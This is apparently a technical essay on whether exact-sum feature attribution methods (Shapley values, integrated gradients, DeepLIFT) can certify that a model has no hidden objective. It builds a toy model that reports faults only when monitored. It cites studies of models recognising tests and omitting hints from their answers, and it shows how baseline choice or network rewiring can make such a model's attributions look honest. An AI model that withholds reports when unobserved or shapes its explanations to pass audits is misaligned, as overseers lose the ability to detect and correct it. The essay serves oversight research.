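# What exact attribution completeness can and cannot reveal about a model's objectives

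## What attribution is and why overseers might rely on it

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number that represents its share in the output. For example, if a bank's model gives a loan application a low score, a method might attribute most of that score to the applicant's debts and a little to a recent change of address. Some of the best-known methods have a property called completeness, which means that the shares add up exactly to the output being divided.

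Exact sums appeal to a model's overseers, meaning the developers, regulators and outside auditors who have to vouch for it. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods for tabular data, describes attributions as an increasingly common "explainability layer" for automated decisions in regulated fields, where people use them to contest a refusal, audit for fairness or satisfy a disclosure rule. It would be harder to use them to check an AI system for aims its overseers don't know about, or for attempts to mislead them. Whether exact sums can help with that depends on which quantity the attributions divide up.

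### Models, baselines and shares

In attribution, a model is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one number, a score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) writes the input as x = (x₁, …, x_d) and the output as f(x). Each xᵢ is a feature, such as the brightness of a pixel, a patient's age or part of the numerical code for a word. When a model chooses among many options, as a language model does when it picks the next word, attribution explains the score of one option.

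One simple way to measure which features matter is to take the gradient. A feature's gradient is the rate at which the score changes when that feature moves slightly from its present value and the others stay fixed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a single-feature example where this method fails. Let f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The score rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only feature that could have raised the score from 0 to 1. The zero correctly describes tiny changes around x = 2, but it doesn't explain why the score is 1 and not 0.

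That person needs a baseline, which is a reference input, or a distribution of inputs, to compare with the input in question. Sundararajan and colleagues motivate this by noting that people assign blame by imagining the situation without the suspected cause. The baseline might be a black picture for an image, or zeros in place of the word codes for a text. Sarpong and Commey list other baselines, including the average input, a blurred image and a paraphrase of the sentence. An attribution is a list of numbers φ₁, …, φ_d, one per feature, each positive or negative and relative to the baseline.

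Suppose an insurance model sets the yearly premium at $400, plus $150 for each past accident and $2 for every thousand kilometres driven. A driver with two accidents who covers 20,000 kilometres pays $740. The baseline is a driver with no accidents who covers 10,000 kilometres and pays $420. Of the $320 difference, $300 is attributed to the accidents and $20 to the distance. If the baseline driver has had one accident instead, the difference falls to $170, of which $150 is attributed to the accidents. Both attributions are correct for the same model and the same driver, but they differ because they use different baselines.

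Completeness, in symbols, is the requirement that

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′),

where x′ is the baseline. When the baseline is a distribution, the average output over that distribution takes the place of f(x′). Depending on the tradition they come from, writers also call the property efficiency, local accuracy, summation-to-delta or conservation. It fixes the total and nothing else. An attribution that put all $320 on the accidents and none on the distance would satisfy it too, so every method needs further rules for dividing the total, and the methods differ in those rules. Sundararajan and colleagues made a modest claim for completeness when they adopted it. They called it a sanity check that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting", useful above all when the score matters as a number, and an insurance premium was their own example.

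Sarpong and Commey also separate a feature's attribution from its causal effect (here called dependence), meaning how the prediction would change if someone intervened on the feature. The two are easy to confuse in the insurance model because its formula only adds terms, so each accident contributes $150 to the sum and removing one lowers the premium by $150. Once features interact, a feature's share of the sum can differ from the effect of changing it.

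### What an overseer is looking for

An objective, as the word is used here, is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about, even as its situation changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a firm that sets prices to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The firm would change its prices if its customers changed, but the rock would not adapt to a wider pipe. The paper's stricter formal test asks whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. A thermostat fails this test because it would not change its behaviour if its heater began to cool the room. Most systems trained by trial and error also fail once training has ended, since their policy is then frozen. The looser definition used here can still cover a frozen model if the model detects changes in its situation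 from its input and adjusts its outputs accordingly.

Even the looser definition is hard to apply. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, relief from hunger, or cheese to eat later, and its behaviour fits all of these goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the narrower claim that the field has no established way to attribute goals to AI agents. It adds that good behaviour may not show that a system has the right goal, since a system with the wrong goal could behave well whenever that served its goal. The same vagueness affects any certification that a model has no hidden objective. This is one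 reason researchers plant objectives in models, so that an audit has a known right answer.

Deceptive computation is internal processing whose role is to give a model's overseer a false belief. A false statement in the output does not by itself show deceptive computation. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines deception by its effects, without reference to intention. A signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief at odds with the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the sender stands to gain. On this view, a language model that invents a reference merely because it can't do better is hallucinating, since it gains nothing from the reader's mistake. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) keeps intention in the definition, but defines it by what an agent does and what it would have done otherwise. Both definitions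 can be applied without looking inside the model. Identifying deceptive computation is harder because it requires finding the processing that produces the misleading signal.

A trigger is an input pattern that makes a model behave in a way it otherwise does not. The most worrying triggers are signs that nobody is checking. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) described a system that does well on its training objective for as long as it needs to, and then pursues its own objective.

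In 2019 this was a thought experiment, but current models have at least one of the abilities it requires. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts, some from safety and capability tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The study measured whether models can tell the difference when asked, not whether they act on it unasked.

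### Why not ask the model?

Language models can give readable explanations of their answers on request. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that these explanations are accurate. A model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to the computation that produced the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Explanations are prone to the same flattery and fabrication as other outputs, so a wrong answer may come with a coherent justification.

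Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured how often models' visible answers omit a hint that their reasoning mentions. Twelve open-weight models that write out their reasoning before the visible answer were given multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4% of these cases, the reasoning contained words related to the hint but the visible answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither text mentioned it. Young counted keywords, a crude method that misses paraphrases, and suspects that the omissions are more likely a side effect of training than an attempt to deceive. Either way, an overseer who reads only the answers misses the hint in most of the cases where it probably mattered.

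Models may also stay silent about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open-weight models and found in each a direction in the internal activations that separates test prompts from ordinary conversations, with scores above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty benchmark gave no sign of awareness of a test. Some of the separation may reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and real conversations, but the direction does have some influence. In several models, pushing the activations towards its "test" side made remarks about being tested more common. Training can make a model even less forthcoming. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 models built with hidden behaviours that they do not confess to when asked.

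Overseers could instead watch a model's behaviour, but this gives weaker evidence if the model can recognise a test. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) notes that behavioural methods in general treat the model as a black box and guarantee little about new situations. Attribution seems to avoid both problems. An overseer computes it from the model's function, so it does not depend on the model's description of itself. The total of a complete attribution also includes every part of the score, whereas a visible answer can fail to mention a hint.

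### The reporting model

We can test that appeal with a small example. A model watches a machine and decides whether to send a fault report. It has two inputs: F is 1 if the machine has a fault and 0 otherwise, and M is 1 if someone is monitoring the model and 0 otherwise. The output is R = F × M, where 1 means that the model sends a report.

| F (fault present) | M (model monitored) | R = F × M | What happens |
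|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No fault, no report |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No fault, no report |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A fault, and no report |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | A fault, and a report |

An honest reporter would compute R = F. The two models differ in only one of the four cases, when there is a fault and nobody is monitoring. An overseer who always tests under monitoring sees only the rows with M = 1, where the model always reports correctly. The trigger is M = 0, which makes the model stay silent about a real fault. Anyone who takes that silence to mean there is no fault forms a false belief. We cannot tell from the formula alone whether an objective lies behind this behaviour.

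The example is much simpler than a real case. No real model receives a clean input labelled M. It would have to infer from scattered cues whether anyone is checking, which is roughly the ability that Li and colleagues measured. But the example model's whole behaviour fits in four rows, so we know exactly what an explanation should reveal. Sarpong and Commey use the same product of two features as their running example, because even this much interaction is enough to make attributions disagree.

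### From exact sums to a certificate

An overseer who hoped to certify a model on the strength of its attributions would need an argument like this one:

1. The attributions account for the whole output.
2. What accounts for the whole output shows everything the output depends on.
3. A hidden objective affects outputs through the inputs.
4. It therefore appears in the attributions, in a form that an overseer can recognise.
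5. That form cannot be altered without altering the model's behaviour.

Conclusion: clean attributions certify that the model has no hidden objective.

"Clean" means that the model's proper job explains every feature's share. In the reporting model, a share for M would be unclean, because whether something is a fault doesn't depend on whether anyone is looking.

The argument is a reconstruction, and none of the works named so far makes it. At least one, *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026), rejects the conclusion, presenting its method as "an analysis tool rather than a certification of model reliability". But each step is tempting, and someone under pressure to approve a model could easily accept them one after another.

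Premise 1 is about completeness, premise 2 about dependence, premise 3 about what it means to have an objective, premise 4 about whether an objective affects the shares in a recognisable way, and premise 5 about whether attributions can change while behaviour stays the same.

Premise 1 is the safest because it is a theorem for several methods, once "the whole output" means the difference from the baseline. People do take the step in Premise 2 in practice, inferring from a small share that there is no dependence. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues used Shapley values, a complete form of attribution. Liu and colleagues took values close to zero to mean that the rules in question had no effect on the measure of patient survival.

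Premise 3 rests on the definition of an objective. A model whose behaviour keeps aiming at the same outcome as situations change has to register those situations, and after training it can do so only through its inputs. The objective may be stored in the model's weights, but it is visible in how outputs respond to inputs. Premise 4 seems easy to support in the reporting model, where one input is labelled "monitored" and an overseer would know how to interpret a share assigned to it. In a language model, the shares are assigned to words, and someone has to work out what a pattern of shares means.

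Premise 5 is included because a developer who wants approval, or a training process that rewards innocent-looking explanations, might make the attributions look innocent without changing the model's conduct. One safeguard would be implementation invariance, the property that two networks computing the same function always receive the same attributions. If a method has this property and the baseline is held fixed, rewiring the network without changing the function it computes cannot change the attributions. To change them, someone would have to change the model's output on some input, though perhaps one that no user would ever send.

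## Exact sums in Shapley values and integrated gradients

Premise 1 of the certificate argument is that the attributions account for the whole output. Shapley values and integrated gradients are the best-known methods with this property. Both proofs are short and assume very little about the model, which suggests that an exact sum reveals little about it.

### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley studied how the members of a group might divide what they earn together. He started from a game, which is a rule v that assigns an amount v(S) to every group S of players, including the empty group ∅. Suppose the players arrive one at a time, and each receives the amount by which their arrival changes the group's value. That amount can depend on who arrived earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders of arrival.

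With d players there are d! = d × (d − 1) × … × 1 orders. In |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! of them, the players ahead of player i are exactly the |S| members of S, because those members can arrive in any order among themselves, and so can the players who come after i. The usual formula follows:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i.

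In any single order of arrival, the first player receives v(first) − v(∅), the second receives v(first two) − v(first), and so on. Every value in between is added once and subtracted once, so these amounts sum to v(everyone) − v(∅). Each player's Shapley value is the average of what they receive over all orders, so the Shapley values have the same sum. This property is completeness, which game theorists call efficiency.

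Efficiency was one of four conditions that Shapley set. The others are symmetry (two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same share), dummy (a player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing) and additivity (a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of their shares in each). Shapley proved that only one division satisfies all four, as *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) recounts. The reason is easiest to see in a two-player game, which can be split into what each player brings alone and an extra amount that arises only when both are present. The dummy condition gives each player their solo amount, symmetry divides the joint amount equally, and additivity lets us add these shares together. The equal division of the joint amount is therefore a convention, and nothing in the game's numbers shows that each player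 caused half of it.

### From a model to a game

A model isn't yet a game, since most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a widely used family of methods that treats the features as players and lets v(S) stand for the model's output when only the features in S are known. There are several ways to fill in the rest:

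- from one baseline x′, so that v(S) is the output for an input with the features in S at their actual values and the others at their baseline values;
- from inputs drawn at random, whatever the values of the features in S, with v(S) as the average output (the marginal version);
- from only those random inputs that match x on the features in S, again with v(S) as the average output (the conditional version).

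In every version, the full group is worth f(x) and the empty group is worth either f(x′) or the average output, so completeness holds for all of them. The marginal and conditional versions divide the same total, but they generally divide it differently when features are correlated. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional version, then approximated them by the marginal one by assuming that features are independent. Usage remains mixed. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) reports that TreeSHAP, the variant for decision trees, implements the marginal version, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. Two audits may therefore report different SHAP values for the same model and decision without either containing an error.

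### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replace the arrivals with a smooth movement. All features start at their baseline values and move together, in a straight line, to their actual values. At each point on the way, the gradient shows how fast the output is changing because of each feature, and the method adds these changes up:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the proof of completeness, let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point of the line, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule, g changes at the rate

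g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)).

The integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0) by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and this equals f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives φ₁ + … + φ_d, so the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), which is completeness.

The proof needs the gradient to exist almost everywhere along the line, which is usually but not always true for neural networks. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two features are equal at every point on the line, so the gradient doesn't exist anywhere along it and the integrated gradients are undefined.

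Shapley values with a single baseline and integrated gradients both use paths from the baseline to the input, which can be pictured as opposite corners of a box. Each order of arrival in the Shapley calculation follows the edges of the box, changing one feature at a time, while integrated gradients follow the diagonal. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that if every feature is split into many tiny features, the Shapley values for a smooth function approach integrated gradients. On any path, the features' shares add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline.

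Each feature's share depends on the path taken from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients attribute the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight path from the baseline. Shapley values attribute 1/2 to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues considered a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

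### The reporting model under different baselines

When the reporting model, R = F × M, reports a fault (F = 1) under monitoring (M = 1), F and M each have a Shapley value of 1/2 relative to the baseline (0, 0). Whichever input changes from 0 to 1 first adds nothing, because the other is still 0, and the second input then adds 1. Each input comes second in one of the two possible orders, so its average contribution is 1/2. Integrated gradients gives the same values. Both inputs equal α along the straight path from the baseline, so the gradient with respect to F is M = α, and its integral from 0 to 1 is 1/2. The same holds for M.

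For the honest reporter, R = F, the shares would be 1 for F and 0 for M, so the share of 1/2 for M reveals a difference that monitored tests cannot. But this result depends on the baseline, as the table shows. Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same numbers in each row.

| Input (F, M) | Baseline (F, M) | Total to divide | Share of F | Share of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), fault reported | (0, 0) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
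| (1, 1), fault reported | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0), fault not reported | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0), fault not reported | (0, 1) | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| (1, 0), fault not reported | (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | −1 |

An overseer who tests only under monitoring might well take the baseline from the same tests, comparing a faulty machine with a working one, both under monitoring. This comparison gives the row with shares 1 and 0, which is the result an honest reporter would produce.

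Whether the attributions reveal an unreported fault, the case that matters most, depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero that conveys "a complete absence of signal". For the reporting model, the most natural such baseline is (0, 0), with no fault and no monitoring. The output is 0 at both this baseline and the input, so the total is 0. Both shares are also 0, and the attributions don't show that a report was withheld. Against a baseline of (1, 1), a monitored fault, M receives −1 because the lack of monitoring removed the report.

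Both methods always give zero to a feature that has the same value in the input and a single baseline, because its value doesn't change between the two. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives an example from images, where black pixels get nothing with a black baseline, even when the model is recognising a blackbird. The paper lists averaging over several baselines, such as a black and a white image, as one remedy. For the unreported fault, averaging over all four combinations of F and M gives 1/8 to F and −3/8 to M. The trigger becomes visible again, though less clearly, because some of the baselines have M = 1. With a real model, an overseer who doesn't know what the trigger is cannot easily make sure that some baselines differ from the input on it.

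Integrated gradients also depend on the model's output for values between 0 and 1, which the table of four cases doesn't specify because F and M never take such values. The formulas F × M and F⁹⁹ × M both fit the table but give different outputs between 0 and 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that integrated gradients divide such a product in proportion to the exponents, so for a reported fault against (0, 0), M's share is 1/2 under the first formula and 1/100 under the second. The Shapley values are 1/2 each under both formulas because they use only the four cases in the table. The same issue arises in language models, since the points between a baseline and the numerical code of a word usually correspond to no word.

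### How much the axioms add

Completeness is one equation in d unknown shares, so d − 1 of them can take any value. An equal split, in which every feature gets (f(x) − f(x′))/d, satisfies it for every model and input. The equal split also satisfies symmetry and additivity. It violates only the dummy condition among Shapley's four, because it gives a share to features that the model ignores.

Equal splits also occur in practice. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients, with ten features, and computed conditional Shapley values using the training data as the distribution. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, the shares still summed exactly, but all ten features received identical shares, although the model used only three of them. The noise had made every value unique, so once any feature was known, only one patient matched and v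 reached its final value. The first feature in each order therefore received the whole difference, and each feature comes first equally often.

In the marginal version, an equal split can be the correct Shapley answer. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers a model that multiplies its features together, where the features are independent and each averages zero. If any feature is unknown, the average output is zero, so every group except the full one has value zero. Each of the d features therefore gets f(x)/d, whether its own value is large or small.

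The case for Shapley values and integrated gradients thus rests on their other axioms, particularly on theorems showing that only one method satisfies a given set of them. For SHAP, the theorem applies to the game but doesn't cover how the game is built from the model. Sundararajan and Najmi concluded that the many ways of building it leave the uniqueness result "meaningless". They also found that Lundberg and Lee's version of the theorem wrongly drops symmetry as redundant. Without symmetry, a method can add features in one fixed order and still meet the remaining conditions. In the reporting model, an auditor could then put M first and report shares of 1 for F and 0 for M, which still sum exactly.

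The original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients were also wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues had argued that only path methods, which add up gradients along a route from baseline to input, satisfy completeness, additivity, the dummy condition and implementation invariance. They had also argued that the straight line is the only single path that treats symmetric features alike. They borrowed the first claim from the economics of cost sharing, where, as Lundstrom and colleagues pointed out, costs never fall as demand rises and nobody's share is negative. Neither assumption holds for neural networks, so routes that double back can also satisfy the four properties. Lerma and Lucas (2021) disproved the second claim in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* by constructing other paths that are straight wherever symmetry requires it and bend elsewhere, though they saw no reason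 to prefer such paths in practice.

In the reporting model, a path that doubles back can expose the trigger when the straight line does not. For the unreported fault (1, 0) with baseline (0, 0), one such path goes through (0, 1) and then (1, 1). Switching monitoring on leaves the output unchanged, adding the fault raises it by 1, and switching monitoring off lowers it by 1. The shares are therefore 1 for F and −1 for M, which add up to 0, as do the straight line's shares of 0 and 0. Lundstrom and colleagues restored the uniqueness of path methods (and averages of them) with an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no share be negative if the output never falls on the way from baseline to input. This rules out the detour. Any complete method that obeys the axiom must give 0 and 0 here, because the output never falls between (0, 0) and (1, 0), and non-negative shares can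 add up to 0 only if they are all 0. An overseer who keeps this baseline therefore gains nothing by switching to another method of this kind.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give several sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients, though none determines which baseline to use. One set starts with methods that use paths that never double back, then adds symmetry and the condition that changing units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, doesn't change the shares. Another requires proportionality, which means that if the baseline is zero and the model depends only on the sum of its features, the shares must be proportional to the features' values. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with (x₁ + x₂)³ at x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1, where the output is 216. Integrated gradients divide it into 180 and 36, a ratio of five to one, while Shapley values divide it into 170 and 46. Whether proportionality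 is desirable depends on the use, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely to exist.

### What a non-zero share proves

The dummy condition supports one inference that an overseer can rely on, provided the baseline is fixed or drawn from a distribution that does not depend on the input. If the function ignores a feature, adding the feature never changes the output and its gradient is always zero, so both methods give it a share of exactly zero. A non-zero share therefore proves that the function depends on the feature somewhere among the points the method evaluated. These points are mixtures of the input and a baseline for Shapley values, and points on the line between the two for integrated gradients.

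Such a share can reveal an unexpected dependence. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they seek, they found that it associated the name "charles" with yes/no questions. This finding does not establish whether the dependence occurs on realistic inputs, however, because their baseline for text was a set of zeros, which they acknowledge is not a valid input.

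A non-zero share also does not prove that the feature mattered in the case at hand. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a feature can have a positive Shapley value even when it is irrelevant to the prediction, meaning that it is never needed to keep the prediction or to change it. The reporting model is an example at (0, 1), where there is no fault and someone is monitoring. Without a fault, the output is 0 whether or not anyone is monitoring. Yet if the four combinations of F and M are equally likely as baselines, the marginal Shapley value of M is 1/8. The model depends on M only when there is a fault.

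In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) prove that integrated gradients and a causal form of Shapley values give zero attribution to a feature that has no effect on the output. They explain that the converse fails because a feature's positive and negative effects can cancel. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two switches is on. With both switches on and a baseline of both off, each switch adds 1 if it is turned on first and subtracts 1 if it is turned on second. Both Shapley values are therefore zero, although changing either switch alone would change the output. Raskutti and colleagues do not claim that such cancellation is common, but they know of no general condition that excludes it for causal Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a broader limit on what complete methods can reveal about a model's behaviour near an input.

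With conditional Shapley values, a non-zero share does not even show that the model uses the feature. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) demonstrate this in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* with a model that copies one of two features, which always have the same value in the data. The honest reporter R = F fits their example if inspectors monitor exactly the faulty machines and half of all machines are faulty. When the model reports a fault, the average output is 1/2 before any feature is known and 1 once we know that M = 1, because every monitored machine is faulty. M therefore adds 1/2 if it is added first and nothing if it is added after F, so its share is 1/4, although the model never uses it. The dummy condition still holds for the game, but the conditional game depends on the data as well as the model, and M does contribute to it. Sundararajan and Najmi saw the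 same effect in their diabetes model, where the seven unused features received non-zero shares.

Besides giving an overseer a false alarm, conditional shares cannot distinguish the honest model from the dishonest model F × M. In these data the two models give the same output for every machine, so the dishonest model's conditional shares are also 1/4 and 1/4. The marginal shares do differ, at 1/2 and 0 for the honest model and 1/4 and 1/4 for the dishonest one. They differ because the marginal version fills in M without regard to F, and so evaluates each model on a fault without monitoring, a combination that never occurs in the data.

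Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version on causal grounds. An algorithm's inputs cause its output, and setting one input leaves the others unchanged, even if the quantities they represent are strongly correlated in the world. One objection, which Sundararajan and colleagues raised about Shapley values in general, is that mixed inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, so that the model's response to them produces artefacts. The marginal version seems the better choice for an overseer looking for hidden behaviour, since a trigger may well be absent from the data. However, some of the dependence this version finds will concern inputs that never arise.

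### Computing cost and error

All these results concern exact values, which are often impossible to obtain in practice. An exact Shapley calculation requires the value of every group of features, and d features form 2^d groups, which is more than a billion for 30 features. The conditional version also depends on how the unknown features vary given the known ones, and that distribution usually has to be estimated.

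A common shortcut is to average over a sample of the orders of arrival. With a single baseline, the sum stays exact however few orders we sample, because the contributions in each order add up to the full difference. In the reporting model, a single sampled order gives shares of either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0 for the reported fault, while the true shares are 1/2 each. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for models of any type, estimates the shares by a weighted regression and imposes the correct total as a constraint. With either shortcut, an exact sum is not evidence that the individual shares are accurate.

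Integrated gradients take less computation. A program approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring it within 5% of the true value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. For the reported fault, their formula with 20 steps gives 0.525 to each feature, for a total of 1.05 instead of the exact 1. Here the total does serve as a check, and they advise developers to compare it with f(x) − f(x′) and add steps if the two don't match. The check is only partial, because errors in different shares can offset each other.

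*GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) combines sampled orders with integration along a path and bounds the numerical error. The part due to sampling shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders. The part due to the integration steps shrinks faster, with the square of the number of steps. More computing reduces only this numerical error. With plain Shapley weights, Fanale's method distributes only half of any joint effect of two features, so in the reporting model its shares would add up to 1/2 however long it ran. An overseer can detect that shortfall from the sum, but to judge sampled Shapley values, the overseer has to repeat the sampling and see how much the individual shares change.

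## Exact sums built from a network's inner steps: DeepLIFT and dynamic linear models

Shapley values and integrated gradients calculate their shares by evaluating a model at many points. Other methods follow the steps of a neural network's calculation, so they need only one pass back through the network. They satisfy premise 1 of the certificate argument just as well, but their shares depend on how the network is built, or on how someone has chosen to rewrite its formula, as well as on the function it computes.

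### DeepLIFT

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. A typical neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a non-linear function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on a reference input (the paper's term for a baseline) and records the difference Δ in every neuron's value between the two runs. The contributions of a neuron's inputs must add up to that neuron's Δ, a requirement called summation-to-delta. This is completeness applied at every step of the calculation as well as to the final output.

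The multiplier from x to y is the contribution of x to y's difference, divided by Δx. It resembles a gradient, but it describes the whole distance from the reference and not a tiny change. Multipliers follow a chain rule. If inputs xᵢ feed neurons yⱼ, which feed z, then

m(xᵢ → z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ → yⱼ) × m(yⱼ → z).

The sum stays exact when steps are chained. The contributions to each yⱼ add up to Δyⱼ, so adding Δxᵢ × m(xᵢ → z) over all i gives Σⱼ Δyⱼ × m(yⱼ → z). This equals Δz because the contributions of the yⱼ to z must also add up to Δz.

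DeepLIFT therefore needs only a rule for each kind of step. In a weighted sum, an input's multiplier is its weight, and the bias drops out because it is the same in both runs. In a function of one input, such as ReLU, all of Δy must come from Δx, so the multiplier is Δy/Δx. Shrikumar and colleagues call this the rescale rule. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that DeepLIFT with this rule is equivalent to the standard procedure for computing gradients, except that it replaces the gradient of each non-linear function with the average slope between the reference value and the actual value.

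A single neuron can compute the reporting model's four cases:

R = ReLU(F + M − 1).

For a reported fault (1, 1) with reference (0, 0), the sum inside the ReLU goes from −1 to 1, a difference of 2, and the output goes from 0 to 1. The multiplier is therefore 1/2, so F and M each get 1/2, as they did under Shapley values and integrated gradients. Multiplying each input by its gradient at (1, 1) would give 1 to each, a total of 2, which exceeds the output change of 1 because of the bias of −1.

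The rescale rule can give misleading attributions when inputs have opposing effects. Shrikumar and colleagues use the example of min(x₁, x₂), which a network can compute as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a reference of zeros, the ReLU outputs 0 for both the input and the reference, so its multiplier is 0. x₁ therefore gets the whole output of 1 and x₂ gets none, even though the ReLU stayed at 0 only because x₂ cancelled x₁ inside it.

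Their second rule, reveal-cancel, separates the difference inside the ReLU into a positive part (here +1, from x₁) and a negative part (−3, from x₂). It measures the effect of each part when added first and when added second, and averages the two. These averages are the Shapley values of a two-player game within one neuron. The positive part raises the ReLU by 1 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, an average of 1/2. The negative part's average effect is −1/2. After the subtraction, x₁ and x₂ each get 1/2 of the output.

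Shrikumar and colleagues also compared the rules on a trained network for which the right answer was known. They generated artificial DNA sequences 200 letters long and inserted short patterns to which two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, bind. One of the network's tasks was to recognise sequences containing both patterns, which, like the product in the reporting model, depends on two inputs together. In some sequences containing both, integrated gradients and the rescale rule gave a strong TAL1 pattern a total score of zero or less. The reveal-cancel rule produced no such misses. The scores from all three methods add up to the right total, apart from numerical error, so checking the sum would not have revealed the misses.

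### One function, several attributions

DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance, so rewiring a network can change its attributions even if its function stays the same. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrated this with two small networks that differ only in whether they subtract a constant inside a ReLU or after it. The same trick works on the reporting model. Consider these two networks:

A = ReLU(9F − 8 − ReLU(1 − M))

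B = ReLU(ReLU(9F − 8) − ReLU(1 − M))

Both output 1 for a monitored fault and 0 in the other three cases. They also agree for every other value of F and M. The extra ReLU changes a value inside B only when 9F − 8 is negative, and in that case both outputs are 0.

For the same reported fault, with reference (0, 0), the total inside A's outer ReLU rises from −9 to 1. F supplies 9 of those 10 units and M supplies 1, so their shares are 0.9 and 0.1. In B, the inner ReLU cuts off most of F's change, so F and M supply one unit each and get 0.5 each. The reveal-cancel rule gives the same figures because no contributions have opposite signs here.

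Since A and B are always equal, anyone can add a multiple of A − B to a network without changing its behaviour. That makes it possible to choose the shares:

| Network | Behaviour | Share of F | Share of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | reports only if monitored | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | reports only if monitored | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.25A − 0.25B | reports only if monitored | 1 | 0 |
| F | honest | 1 | 0 |
| F + A − B | honest | 1.4 | −0.4 |

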